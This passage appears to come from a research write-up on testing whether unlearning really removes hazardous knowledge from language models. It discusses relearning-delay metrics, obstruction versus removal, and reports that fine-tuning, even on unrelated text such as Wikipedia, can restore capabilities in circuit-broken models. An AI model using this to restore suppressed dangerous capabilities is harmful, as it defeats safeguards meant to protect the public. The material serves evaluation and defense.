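$E_t$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps, and $E^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. The unlearning method is designed to maximize the delay. It is a form of gradient difference that also shrinks the weights and adds random noise to them.

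A model can have a large delay and still retain the knowledge, because the measure combines how badly the model starts with how quickly it improves. Suppose a model that never saw the data starts with an excess error of 3 and halves it at every step. Its total delay is 6. An unlearned model starts at 9 because gradient ascent has made it confidently wrong, but it loses two-thirds of its excess error at every step. Its total delay is 13.5, more than twice as large, even though it relearns faster and has the lower error from the third step onwards.

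Tran and Woo prove an upper bound that has the same two parts. For a convex loss and plain gradient descent,

$$\text{delay} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\, \big( L - L^* \big)$$

$L$ is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set, and $L^*$ is the lowest loss that training can reach. The fraction is the condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature of the loss, and a larger value makes training harder. A method can raise the bound without erasing anything, either by making the model worse at the start or by making the loss harder to descend. A higher upper bound also doesn't guarantee a longer delay, and neural network losses aren't convex.

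Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence of removal when the unlearning method trains the model to relearn slowly. A tester should check whether the model relearns about as slowly as a retrained model, and treat much slower relearning as a sign of obstruction, as with the MNIST models. Fine-tuning on independent facts, or with a different training algorithm, may then show whether the knowledge is still there.

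Obstruction can still be useful if it holds up under many kinds of training, because it makes misuse harder even though the knowledge remains. But a developer who relies on it is assuming that nobody will find a training setting that gets around it.

### Claims about a released model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them. If a modest amount of training on easily obtained data brings a capability back, the developer can't claim that the release keeps the capability from users, whether the training revealed it or taught it. The control matters for the separate claim that unlearning removed the capability.

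Recovery after training on unrelated facts or ordinary text undermines both claims. Users could restore the capability without hazardous data. The circuit-broken models' response to training on Wikipedia suggests that a company could also restore it by accident while adapting the model to its own documents.

A developer has much better evidence if the unlearned model relearns no faster than a filtered one across a wide range of data and settings. That result would show that, in those tests, unlearning left no more of a head start than leaving the data out would have. It wouldn't show that the capability is unavailable to users who have the missing material. Fine-tuning overcame filtering itself in the protein models, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models performed well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

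If the unlearned model relearns more slowly than the control, the developer can claim that it resists the training the testers tried, and should state the amount of training and the kind of data used. That resistance offers little extra protection if the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, because users can't run the training.
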